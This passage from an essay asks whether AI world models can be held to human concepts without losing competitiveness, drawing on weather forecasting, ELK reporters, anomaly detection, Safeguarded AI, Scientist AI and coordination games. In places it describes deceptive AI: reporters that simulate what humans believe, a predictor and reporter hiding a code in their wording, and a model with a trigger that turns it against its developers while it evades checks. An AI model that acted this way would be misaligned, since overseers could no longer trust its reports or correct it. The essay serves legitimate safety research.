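Conventional weather forecasts also use human concepts. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes, describes the air in each by quantities such as temperature, wind, pressure and humidity, and uses the laws of physics to calculate how they change over a short time. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so the model represents them with approximate formulas that scientists wrote and adjusted.

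A learned weather model takes in and forecasts the same quantities as a physics-based one, but gradient descent determines the calculation in between. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a learned model into operation alongside its physics-based system, one of the leading systems of that kind. According to ECMWF (2025), the learned model does better on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, by up to 20%, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

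In July 2025 the centre added a learned ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF says the ensemble runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) again reports gains of up to 20%, this time including surface temperature, but the learned ensemble runs at a lower resolution.

"Up to 20%" applies to the best measures, not the average one. The energy comparison covers only making a forecast and leaves out training. Both learned systems also depend on physics. Their forecasts start from a complete picture of the atmosphere, which ECMWF builds from scattered satellite, balloon and ground-station readings using its physics-based system. Much of their training data comes from the same process applied to past weather. ECMWF therefore can't simply switch off the physics-based system, although a few newer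 models forecast directly from observations.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google on forecasts of temperature two metres above land in 2022. The forecasts were scored on how much probability they put close to what happened. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 25% and 17% better than the physics-based one.

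Wessel and colleagues also tested the physics-based ensemble after a simple statistical correction. If m is the average of its forecasts and s² their variance, the corrected forecast is a bell curve with

mean = a + b · m + a seasonal adjustment

variance = γ + δ · s²

The seasonal adjustment adds two numbers, for a total of six to fit for each place and forecast length. This correction alone improved the score by 14%. So more than half of the better model's 25% advantage could be gained without any new concept of the atmosphere, by correcting forecasts that were regularly too cold in one place or too confident in another. The rest might come from better approximations of clouds and soil or from regularities that nobody has described, but the scores don't show which.

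### Record heat and record wind

Human concepts are most likely to have an advantage in forecasting unprecedented weather, because the laws of physics hold at temperatures that no station has recorded, while a network has to extrapolate from milder examples. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models were worse than physics-based models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

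Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined that conclusion in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, using three learned models and ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. A record was a value beyond any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and month.

| Model | Heat records missed | Cold records missed | Wind records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms |
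|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics | 47% | 49% | 62% | 65% |
| Aurora | 73% | 65% | 90% | 29% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 70% | 91% | 50% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 94% | 96% | 50% |

The physics-based model correctly forecast far more records than the learned models but also raised more false alarms about heat. When Biegert and colleagues scored the models only on days when a record occurred, the physics-based model usually did better, because false alarms didn't count. The learned models did better at longer range on a score that counted false alarms and weighted them more heavily than misses. Most of the difference came from how often each model forecast an extreme. The models were about equally good at distinguishing situations that led to records from those that didn't.

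The training objective explains much of this. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 40°C or 32°C with equal probability, and the record is 38°C. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average, 36°C, so it never forecasts a record. A physics-based run simulates one possible course of the weather, so it gives 40°C half the time. It catches half the records, and half of its record forecasts are false alarms. Its average squared error is 32, twice the first model's 16. Both forecasts are based on the same information, and differ only in that one gives the average and the other gives a single possible outcome.

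Probabilistic forecasts avoid the problem because they can include both possibilities. In Wessel and colleagues' comparison, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two learned ensembles. The learned models' scores for predicting the probability of a record three days ahead were also 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. The simple correction to the physics-based ensemble reduced its share of records hotter than every forecast to 9–16%, but did so by predicting records too often, and improved its probability score by only 14%.

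The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis of the weather, which contains about 796,000 local heat records for 2022. A second reconstruction, ERA5, contains about 623,000, and only 317,000 appear in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble did better on records three days ahead, when it was night over most of the world's land. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, though by only 7% and 10% at that range.

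*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends the comparison to rain, wind and air pressure, and finds that learned models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. Physics-based models may still have an advantage for the strongest storms. Biegert and colleagues cite several studies in which learned models persistently underestimated the intensity and peak winds of cyclones. Wessel and colleagues covered one variable in one year, and they don't rule out that networks fail in weather far outside their training data. Heat that breaks a record by a degree or two doesn't seem to be far enough outside that data to make them fail.

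### Keeping the equations

A forecaster can combine human-designed and learned parts. NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses physical equations for the large-scale movement of air and a neural network for processes those equations can't resolve, such as cloud formation. Gradient descent trains the network while it is connected to the equations, so the network learns corrections that work well with them.

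Kochkov and colleagues reported that NeuralGCM was competitive with fully learned models on forecasts of one to ten days, and with ECMWF's ensemble on forecasts of up to fifteen. It could also simulate decades of climate with far less computation than a conventional model. These results are encouraging for restricting models to human concepts, because NeuralGCM forecast about as well even though part of its calculation follows laws that a physicist can read. However, they found that it didn't extrapolate to climates very different from today's, so keeping the physical equations wasn't enough to make the learned part generalize that far.

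It is also less detailed than its rivals. The version available to Wessel and colleagues describes the atmosphere at points 1.5 degrees apart, about 170 kilometres at the equator, compared with a quarter of a degree for the other models. It doesn't forecast temperature near the ground, so they had to leave it out of their main comparison. ECMWF says it is exploring hybrids too, but the systems it put into operation in 2025 were fully learned.

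### Free in the middle, fixed at the ends

The learned predictors in both fields keep inputs and outputs that people designed, and only the calculation between them is learned. Stockfish's network takes the positions of the pieces and returns a score for how good they are. A learned weather model takes temperatures, winds and pressures and returns predictions of the same quantities. AlphaFold similarly takes a protein's sequence and returns its shape.

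GraphCast forecasts the weather six hours ahead, then takes its own forecast as the new input and repeats the process. A ten-day forecast therefore passes through human-defined variables 40 times. In effect, the model has a bottleneck of labelled concepts every six hours and is free to use its own representations only in between. It can still outperform models that follow physical equations throughout.

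That bottleneck is very wide, though, with many quantities at each of about a million points. Together they describe the large-scale atmosphere almost completely. A chess position is nearly as complete, since the pieces and their squares determine almost everything that can legally happen next. In both cases, the information the human description leaves out, I(Y;S|C) in the earlier formula, is close to zero, so requiring these concepts does little harm.

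People also get what they want directly from a weather model's output. Someone planning a picnic needs Saturday's temperature and rainfall, which the model forecasts, and doesn't need to know how it represents clouds. But what the vault's owner needs to know about the diamond is somewhere in the free part. She also has to worry about tampering, whereas no one controls the weather to produce misleading measurements.

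Good performance by models whose inputs and outputs are human variables is therefore weak support for restricting the variables in between to human concepts. In a general world model, the important variables may not be among the inputs or outputs, and nobody has a list of human concepts that describes the world as completely as pieces and squares describe a chessboard.

### From two fields to a world model

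The gaps in these fields may overstate the penalty for a concept restriction. Stockfish's old formula used human concepts, but people also had to write the rules for combining them, in code short enough to maintain and fast enough to run. Physics-based forecasts similarly rely on approximations that scientists set by hand. A developer training a model under a concept restriction could keep the human concepts and let gradient descent learn how to combine them, as the developers of NeuralGCM partly did. The 93 Elo and 25% gaps include the penalty for setting these rules and approximations by hand.

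Other features of these fields favour human-designed predictors. Chess has exact rules, and the basic equations of the atmosphere have been known for more than a century. People have much less complete descriptions of fields such as cell biology or market behaviour. If learned predictors won even where human concepts were unusually good, their lead could be larger in those fields. ARC's report suggested that science might keep up with gradient descent in physics. In weather forecasting, the physics was mostly right, but calculating its consequences in enough detail took too much computation.

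Both fields also have an unusual amount of data. Stockfish can generate billions of positions, and weather models learn from decades of global records. A flexible learner with this much data needs little of the guidance that human concepts gave in the lock example, where observations were few.

Chess provides a little evidence about unfamiliar cases. In the discussion of Kaufman's match, one participant had found that the network played badly in chess variants it hadn't learned. Kaufman tried games in which Stockfish started a pawn or two down, which is rare in ordinary play. The network still seemed much stronger than the hand-written formula, though its advantage may have been slightly smaller. A world model that has to judge a plan nobody has ever tried might face a much larger change than a missing pawn, and neither field tests how accurate its forecasts would be in that case.

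## Can the cost be avoided by translating the model or designing it differently?

A developer could leave the predictor's concepts alone and train a reporter to translate them into human ones. In a reply to Karnofsky, included in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, Xu argued that training the predictor takes most of the computation and that training the reporter might take only 10% as much.

For a developer whose computation grows fivefold a year, doubling the reporter's training would then mean a delay of less than three weeks, and doubling the predictor's would mean nearly five months. Requiring human concepts could cause an even longer delay, since Xu thought it might prevent the predictor from using concepts that make reasoning much more efficient.

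### What the 10% leaves out

Xu presented the 10% as a hope. It is plausible if the reporter can reuse the predictor's work, as in ARC's design, where the two share most of their computation. But the reporter still has to contain the translation, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how complicated that could become as the predictor's Bayes net grows. A reporter attached to a predictor that models physical fields might have to work up from fields to atoms to molecules to bodies before it could report how many people are in a room.

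If a predictor counts as knowing only what it uses to make predictions, the reporter that translates its knowledge into human concepts may never need to be much more complicated than the predictor and the human's own picture of the world combined. But that limit would still allow a reporter as large as the predictor, which could double the total size of the system.

The figure also assumes a single reporter. For a practical attempt, ARC recommends training multiple reporters with different methods and data, so that the owner can investigate if any of them reports tampering. Twenty reporters at 10% each would together take twice as much training as the predictor.

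Running the reporter also takes time. It has to help score plans during the SmartVault's search, rather than only check the hundred plans with the best footage afterward, because all hundred might involve a rigged camera. If the reporter adds 10% to the time spent on each plan, the search gets through about 9% fewer plans, which is a small loss.

Even so, translation seems to reduce competitiveness less than the more severe concept restrictions do. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to train a reporter that reliably translates the model.

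### Ways to reward an honest reporter

Training can produce a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has learned into human terms, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe. Both pass every test on cases that people understand. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for another property that training could reward, and found a counterexample to each one they tried.

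One idea is to penalise slow reporters, because a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to work out from the footage what a person would conclude. But looking things up could also be slow if the predictor's net has 10 trillion nodes, and reasoning like a person might be quick on the training cases.

Another idea is to penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished predicting the footage. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. But suppose a skilled robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can work out that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it has either the truth or what the owner will believe can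 therefore answer sooner than the honest one.

A translator should also work only with the predictor whose concepts it translates, whereas a simulator needs only the footage and works with almost any predictor. So training could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could get around this by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. Storing that description takes few parameters if the predictor is large but simple to describe, like a physics model that applies the same laws to every atom.

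The last idea is to compare answers across cases. If a reporter mentions tampering when it is obvious but not in a nearly identical case where it is hidden, people have reason to suspect a simulator. Xu discusses a way around this test. Suppose the human net has N nodes and the predictor's has a trillion times N. A reporter could use a net of 2N nodes, slightly better than the human one. Xu expects this to remove most of the suspicious patterns, because the largest ones come from where human and machine probabilities differ most. The reporter would be slightly less consistent than a translator but could make up for it by being faster and simpler.

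These counterexamples show that each method can fail, but not that it usually will. ARC thought a combination of methods might plausibly work in practice for straightforward translation, but expected it to fail for large models that do their own learning or search internally.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) 2022 contest didn't settle the matter either. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the announcement groups the main types of proposal by their counterexamples.

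A different design would have the predictor ask the reporter questions in natural language and use the answers. This would meet Christiano's condition that any useful restriction must make the answers affect the predictions. But the predictor and reporter could hide a code in their wording, or the predictor might ask only trivial questions, such as what the input was. Penalising long answers makes a code harder to hide, but it also limits what the predictor can learn from the reporter. The loss might be small if the predictor needs only a short summary.

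### Imitative generalization, step by step

Imitative generalization is meant to get the efficiency of gradient descent while keeping the result in a form people can use. In a standard example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is standing on snow. A network trained on these photographs might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky", a rule a person would find silly, and then fail on photographs of huskies on grass.

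The method has four steps:

1. Write a candidate set of instructions, z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf".
2. Ask people how plausible the instructions are, and how likely each label would be if the instructions were right. Train models to imitate both kinds of judgment, because people can't assess every candidate.
3. Search for the instructions with the best total score, which adds plausibility to success at predicting the known labels. Keep asking people about the new candidates the search turns up, so that the imitations stay accurate.
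4. Give the winning instructions to people, have them label new photographs, and train a final model to imitate their labels.

If people give the snow rule one chance in 1,000 and the wolf rule one chance in 10, the snow rule's penalty is about 10 bits and the wolf rule's is about 3.3 bits. Both rules fit the known photographs equally well, so the wolf rule scores better overall.

For the SmartVault, z would be a change to people's whole picture of the world. Someone who adopted the best z could operate the vault using knowledge that scientists don't yet have, such as knowledge of a weakness in its transistors, and label what happened. This would give the reporter training examples that people couldn't produce with their ordinary understanding.

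It is hard to find a form for z that can hold everything a network might learn and that people can still use. People can read text, but a written account of everything a vision network has learned would be enormously long, and gradient descent can't adjust words the way it adjusts weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which reviews the idea under its original name, describes it as ambitious, with many details still to work out.

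Another option is to make z a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 detects dogs' ears". People can then use parts of it without understanding how they work. For example, if a blind person had to label the photographs, written instructions would have to explain how to find edges in a grid of pixels. The job would be much easier with working detectors for ears and tails.

The notes have to be true, though. If the search mislabels the snow detector as a "husky detector", the notes still predict the training labels perfectly. A person might catch this by noticing that the supposed husky detector takes no input from ears, fur or tails, but only if the network has parts a person can recognise.

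### When the best beliefs leave out the diamond

In the counterexample from Christiano and colleagues, the best-predicting net may have no recognisable parts, such as nodes for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopts that net can label only the footage, so the reporter gets no useful examples.

Enough data can outweigh any fixed penalty for implausibility, as in the example of the relay. This includes the penalty for giving up every familiar concept, which people would find very odd.

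A developer could increase the penalty along with the data, or forbid changes that drop the diamond. That would be a concept restriction, and it would bring back the disadvantage the method was meant to avoid. Imitative generalization therefore helps most in the intermediate cases, where the best model extends human concepts in ways people wouldn't have found on their own.

### A comprehensible match for every model

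Christiano's condition for a restriction to remain competitive, even when the most efficient way of thinking is alien to people, is roughly that

for every model M there is a comprehensible model H with performance(H) ≥ performance(M) and size(H) ≈ size(M)

For the small network that adds numbers using angles, H could be the same network with notes giving each frequency and the trigonometric rule that combines them. The notes take up little room and don't slow the network down.

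Such a model might exist but be impractical to find. For example, programmers can scramble a program so that it runs as before but nobody can follow it. The original program is a comprehensible version of similar size, but recovering it from the scrambled one might take far more computation than running either. A developer competing with others needs a method that finds H using not much more computation than it takes to train M.

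Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where the instructions for identifying a human concept inside the predictor would be more complex than the predictor itself, and so would take up more space than the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If so, someone who proposes an H can at least test it. But an explanation could fit perfectly and still be much too long to use, so their argument supports only part of Christiano's condition.

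The condition is also stricter than a developer needs, because it covers every possible model and a developer only has to match the models that rivals build. The evidence from AlphaZero suggests that some of a superhuman model's concepts meet the condition, but it doesn't show whether the rest do.

### What a larger budget would buy

A developer who accepts a large loss of capability can simply train the model to predict what people would predict. For the lock that people describe only as cold or warm, such a model forecasts a 50% chance of jamming, as people do, even if its sensors detect the relay.

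Christiano didn't know of an alternative that would require more resources without limiting how capable the AI could become. He thought finding one would be major progress, and probably most of the way to a full solution.

ARC objected that having AI assistants expand human knowledge would take too much computation. A participant in the 2022 discussion asked whether the problem was already solved for anyone with unlimited computation. The reply was that the approach would probably still fail without a lot more work, though the counterexamples become stranger and less clear. Relying on scaled-up human deliberation would probably require solving the whole alignment problem along the way.

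This weakens the idea that developers could make AI safe and are just unwilling to accept a large loss of competitiveness. For the hardest version of the problem, nobody could say how large that loss would be.

### ARC's later work on explanations

The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on finding what it calls "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior", which explain how networks produce their outputs. A computer could use these explanations even if people couldn't read them.

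ARC described one application, mechanistic anomaly detection, in late 2022. In the vault example, researchers would collect cases where the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond and everyone is confident that the diamond is there. They would then try to explain those forecasts in terms of the predictor's own variables. When the predictor later forecasts such a picture for a new plan, a program would check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast. If someone had rigged the camera, the forecast would have a different explanation, and the program would raise an alarm.

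The predictor can use any concepts, and the owner never has to find out which variable represents the diamond. That would avoid both restricting the predictor's concepts and translating them. But harmless changes, such as replacing the vault's lamp, can also produce a familiar picture in an unfamiliar way. If the program flags every unfamiliar cause, the search will have to reject good plans, and the vault will perform worse than a rival's.

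Nobody could write a full mathematical proof of why a large network behaves as it does, so ARC has instead looked for explanations that support good estimates. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related. Suppose a disaster requires 30 conditions, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the disaster's probability is 0.5^30, or about one in a billion. It would take about a billion random tests, on average, to observe the disaster once, while the estimate takes one line of arithmetic.

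*Competing with sampling* reports that since 2025 ARC has specifically aimed to beat random sampling at estimating properties of a network's outputs. To apply this to safety, a second program would recognise catastrophic outputs. Developers could then use a good estimate of how often such outputs would occur to train the model to make them rarer, even if no test had ever produced one.

In an early test in 2024, Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Methods that model the network's internal activity did better than random sampling, but importance sampling did better still. It searches for inputs likely to produce the output and then corrects for having favored them, so it needs no explanation of the network.

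Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a more fundamental problem in a discussion with Xu. Suppose a model will turn against its developers once someone factors a certain very large number, and it runs many separate checks to make sure nobody is fooling it. If the number really has been factored, all the checks will pass together. An estimate of the chance that they all pass will be far too low if it treats them as independent, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of checks. With 30 checks that each have a 50% chance of passing and always agree, the true probability is 50%, but the estimate is about one in a billion.

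To find the common cause, an algorithm needs something like an understanding of what the network is doing. Shah noted that this isn't impossible in principle, because gradient descent is also an algorithm and produced the understanding in the first place. Xu shared Shah's concern and thought it fairly unlikely that everything would work out as ARC hoped, though he had fallback options that rely more on experiments.

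In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls finding explanations and using them against misalignment "an ambitious bet", which seems a fair description of the work so far. If it succeeds, the predictor can keep its alien concepts, and its competitiveness will depend on how much computation is needed to explain it.

### Safeguarded AI

Other researchers want to design the world model to be readable. The largest such public programme is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched with £59 million. David "davidad" Dalrymple designed it. People would write a specification of what must not happen and, with help from AI, a mathematical world model that experts can inspect. An AI system would then propose a plan or a controller, with a proof that, according to the world model, the chance of violating the specification stays below a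 set limit. A simple program can check the proof.

The AI that proposes plans can be opaque, because the guarantee depends only on the world model, the specification and the proof. Only the world model used to check its plans has to use human concepts. An earlier version of Dalrymple's plan would also have restricted the AI's training data. Specialised AI systems would help build the world model, and developers would then discard them and train a new system only on simulations from that model, without access to the original data.

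A readable model can account for what its concepts leave out by giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For the lock, a model with only the concepts "cold" and "warm" would need a range that puts the chance of jamming as high as 90%. If the owner requires a chance below 20%, the checker will never approve using the lock. A rival who can read the relay will find that the lock is safe enough in two of its four states. The restricted developer therefore misses opportunities to use the lock, but isn't falsely assured that it is safe.

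Dalrymple proposes to deal with competitive pressure by starting in fields where guarantees are very valuable. An electricity grid operator might prefer a slightly less efficient controller with a proof of safety to a more efficient one that nobody dares to use. This approach is plausible for grids but less so for writing software or trading shares, where customers already accept systems without proofs. ARIA has funded teams to develop the mathematical languages and tools and to look for applications, but nobody has produced such a guarantee for an AI system acting freely in the world.

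Critics object that a proof covers the model, not reality. If the vault's model leaves out a weakness in the transistors, the diamond can disappear even though the proof is flawless. The programme's supporters reply that the model only has to bound what might happen, not predict it exactly. A monitor can also compare observations with the model as the system runs and hand over to a simple backup controller if they don't match. This is a good reply for a power grid, where faults show up in the measurements. It is much weaker against tampering, because a plan that produces the expected readings won't trigger the backup.

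### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, proposed another design with colleagues in early 2025 and that June launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If T stands for a theory, the intended answer is

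P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, T) · P(T | data)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose one theory, with an 80% probability, implies a 1% chance that a plan harms someone, and another, with a 20% probability, implies a 50% chance. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11%. A system that acted on its favourite theory alone would put the risk at 1%. With thousands of possible theories, the calculation is too long to do exactly, so the developers would train a network to approximate it.

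Bengio and colleagues also want the system to distinguish "someone wrote that the diamond is safe" from "the diamond is safe". It would treat the first as an observation and the second as a hidden cause that may or may not explain it. This is meant to address the same failure that the human simulator exhibits.

Giving a hidden variable an English name doesn't guarantee that the variable matches the name, though. A variable called "the diamond is safe" could instead track whether a careful observer would conclude that the diamond is safe, and the two agree in every case people can check. Supporters can reply that a theory has to explain all the data, including cases where observers turned out to be wrong, and that variables that match their names should give the simplest explanation. That might work if human concepts are a natural way to describe the world. In the worst case, the problem ARC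 had with its reporters remains.

Scientist AI faces a competitive difficulty because companies want AI that acts. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the danger of another agent's proposed actions and blocks those above a threshold. The agent then keeps whatever concepts it has. If the guardrail needs as much computation as the agent and checks every step, it doubles the computation needed to run the system, but checking only the risky steps could add far less. The 2025 proposal is a research plan and doesn't compare the design with an agent trained on the same budget, so it provides no basis for calculating a compute multiplier.

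### A world model that stands alone

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, argues that developers need to understand an AI's world model but not its plans or habits. With a readable world model, they could give the AI goals that refer to the diamond itself instead of pictures of it. They could also build a new system around the world model and discard the original system.

He expects this to be feasible because different parts of a mind have to read and update its world model, so they need a consistent format, much as different programs can open the same type of file. Researchers who worked out the format could read the whole model at once, without decoding its variables one by one. A collection of habits doesn't need a common format.

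Current systems only partly fit this picture. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower as though the tower were in Rome. But when they asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. In a unified world model, the edit would have changed both sets of answers. Ruthenis expects more general systems to pool their knowledge better, because events in one area affect another. For example, an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them can use the argument to judge how distracted its opponent is.

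In 2025 he proposed producing the world model without an agent attached, by searching for a compact and well-organised description of the data. The agenda is still theoretical, but if he is right that efficient abstractions are features of the world itself, the most efficient model would also be one that people could learn to read, and there would be little or no competitive penalty.

A common objection to Ruthenis's argument is that even a fairly strong form of natural abstraction covers only some concepts. "Tree" and "dog" may appear in every good model, but many other concepts may have several rough matches or none, depending on how developers trained the system. Producing a model from scratch partly answers this objection, since the training method can then favour readable structure. But unless the most readable structure always predicts best, favouring it again restricts which concepts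 the model can use.

Separating the world model from the system that uses it might also slow the system down. Xu made this argument against a related plan, in which developers find a trained AI's search procedure and give it a new goal. Stockfish's search is general, but it is strong because of shortcuts that only help it win at chess. Someone who wanted it to end up with as many pawns as possible couldn't use them. Xu thinks such shortcuts multiply a system's speed, so a general-purpose design would be hopelessly slow by comparison. He imagines the gap as less like being ten times worse and more like having only support vector machines, an older learning method, against a rival who has gradient descent.

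Daniel Kokotajlo, who was defending the plan, replied that he didn't expect competition to be that intense, and that a system that pursued human values inefficiently might still pursue them well enough. Whether he is right depends on how much of a disadvantage developers would tolerate and whether their rivals would exploit it.

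## Could coordination make a costly restriction practical?

A competitive disadvantage matters less if rivals accept it too. Cotra objected in 2022 to forcing human concepts on a predictor, but allowed that it might be practical if predictions got only slightly worse and developers agreed to avoid the scarier kind of training.

ARC chose not to look for a solution that needs such an agreement. In a footnote about a different hope, Christiano and colleagues explain that they focus on the worst case, where AI systems can quickly build very useful models of the world that nobody understands. They want to remove the economic incentive to take risks even then, when it would be enormous. An agreement leaves the incentive in place and relies on everyone to resist it. That is a good reason for a research group to look for something better, but it doesn't imply that an agreement would fail if the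 restriction made AI systems only moderately less competitive.

### A game with two developers

Imagine two developers, A and B, who each decide whether to restrict their world model to human concepts. If they make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one trains without the restriction, that developer gains g from the other's earnings because its model predicts better. Every unrestricted model also carries some risk of disaster, which lowers both developers' expected earnings by 1. In the table, A's earnings come first.

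| | B restricts | B doesn't restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 5, 5 | 4 − g, 4 + g |
| A doesn't restrict | 4 + g, 4 − g | 3, 3 |

With g = 2, each developer does better by dropping the restriction, whatever the other does. It earns 6 instead of 5 if its rival keeps the restriction, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival drops it. So both drop it and earn 3, though each would earn 5 if both kept it. An agreement to keep it would help them both, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

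With g = 0.5, a developer that drops the restriction while its rival keeps it earns 4.5 instead of 5. If the rival has already dropped it, dropping it too earns 3 instead of 3.5. Each developer now does better by restricting whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement.

In this game, dropping the restriction always changes a developer's earnings by g − 1, so developers drop it when g is above 1 and keep it when g is below 1. If researchers lowered the restriction's cost, g, from 2 to 0.9, they would therefore achieve as much as a perfectly enforced treaty.

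The loss of 1 includes only harm to the developers themselves. If an accident would mostly hurt other people, a developer's own share might be 0.1, and the developer would then drop a restriction if keeping it meant losing 0.5. The value of g depends on the market as well as the model. If a restriction puts a developer seven months behind, the developer may lose little where customers rarely switch suppliers, and a great deal where the first to arrive keeps the customers.

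### More rivals, mistakes and time

Adding developers makes an agreement more valuable, but it doesn't make any of them more willing to keep it. The threshold stays at 1, provided each unrestricted developer takes a total of g in equal shares from the others. But the harm adds up as more developers drop the restriction. If ten developers all drop it, each earns 5 − 10 = −5, when each could have earned 5.

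The harm from each unrestricted model may not simply add up, though. Suppose every developer would lose 10 in a disaster, and each unrestricted model has a separate 10% chance of causing one. The first unrestricted model adds an expected loss of 1. The second adds only 0.9, because the first might have caused the disaster anyway. In general, a model that joins k others adds 0.9^k. With g = 0.5, no developer gains by being the first to drop the restriction. But a developer with seven unrestricted rivals would add only 0.48, so it gains by joining them. In a field of ten, it is therefore stable for all the developers to restrict their models, and also stable for none of them to do so. They would need an agreement mainly to assure one another that the rest will restrict their models, and it could work without penalties.

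Coordination is harder when developers disagree about the danger. Suppose g, the value of alien concepts, is 0.5 and the true loss is 1, so that any developer who knows both values keeps the restriction. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of estimating the loss at below 0.5, the chance that at least one drops the restriction is about 10% with two developers and 40% with ten. Misjudging g can also cause problems, since two developers who think it is 2 will both drop the restriction and earn 3. Publishing a well-measured compute multiplier might be enough to change their minds.

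If the cost grows with scale, g may start below the threshold and cross it later. If g starts at 0.5 and grows 20% a year, it passes 1 in just under four years. The danger should also grow as models become more capable, and if it grows as fast as g, restricting remains the better choice. Otherwise developers will find the agreement easiest to sign in the early years, when they would restrict their models anyway, and hardest to keep after g crosses the threshold.

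Developers also release one model after another, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose g = 2, each restricts as long as it believes the other does, and after every round the contest continues with probability δ. A cheat earns 6 a round until its rival finds out, then 3 a round, because the rival drops the restriction as well. If discovery takes L rounds, cheating doesn't pay as long as

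6 − 3δ^L ≤ 5, so δ^L ≥ 1/3

With δ = 0.7, this holds for up to three rounds of undetected cheating but not four. The agreement therefore depends on how quickly others detect a violation. It also depends on developers expecting another round, since a developer who believes the next model will settle the contest has little to fear from retaliation.

### What the agreement would forbid

Someone would have to write down what counts as a human concept, and draw the line somewhere between the concepts people use today and all those they could ever learn. Negotiators might start from a fixed list, such as the 33,732 labels that Madsen and colleagues assembled. Someone would then have to decide on additions, and developers would have to wait for that decision before using any new concept that gradient descent found useful. Slow decisions could easily set developers back more than the restriction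 itself.

The text would also have to specify how closely a variable must track its concept and how much of the prediction must depend on it. Developers could game a simple numerical target. For example, if the rule required concepts to supply 85% of each word's score, a developer could meet it by moving information into unlabelled "concepts", as Steerling-8B's training partly does.

Better tests exist for some kinds of cheating. In the lock example, a model encoded the relay's state in its score for "cold", using 0.99 when the lock would probably jam and 0.90 when it probably wouldn't. An inspector could replace the model's scores with the true labels, 1 for cold and 0 for warm, and check whether the forecasts get worse. An honest model should do about as well as before. If the cheating model treats 1 as it treats 0.99 and 0 as it treats 0.01, it will forecast a jam every time, and its average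 loss will rise from 0.469 bits to about 1.7.

To run that test, an inspector needs the model's weights, a set of labelled examples and permission to interfere with the model's calculation. The test covers only the labelled layer, so the inspector can't use it to learn whether the network before that layer uses human concepts, or what information a residual channel carries past it.

### Could anyone see a violation?

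An outsider probably could not tell whether a developer was following the restriction. Customers see only a model's inputs and outputs, and two models can give the same answers with quite different variables inside. A developer could also show inspectors a compliant model and keep an unrestricted one for its own research. Inspectors would have to examine the training code and the records of each large training run, and they would need some way to know that they had seen every run.

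Weak detection makes penalties less useful. If inspectors catch a violation with probability d and the penalty is f, a developer will comply when

g − 1 < d · f

With g = 2, the penalty must exceed 4 if inspectors catch a quarter of violations, and 20 if they catch one in twenty. A developer in this game earns only 5 in a good round, so it might be unable to pay the larger penalty.

According to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worried about trade secrets. A concept restriction would make this conflict worse because, if the restriction works, an inspector can read what the model has learned, which may be the most valuable thing the developer owns. Inspectors could limit their reports to a pass or a fail,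 but then everyone else would have to trust their judgment on questions that researchers still dispute.

### A rule about words

A rule that models must reason in readable language is easier to state than a rule that their world models must use human concepts, but the argument for coordination is the same. Delaney, Guest and Araujo warn in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models that reason without human language might perform comparably for less money. Everyone might benefit if developers kept reasoning readable, but a single developer might abandon it for fear of being outcompeted.

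Some researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They argue that the kind of coordination needed depends on how large this tax is compared with the benefit to society. The options they list include voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. OpenAI uses the same term for the extra computation used when the model runs.

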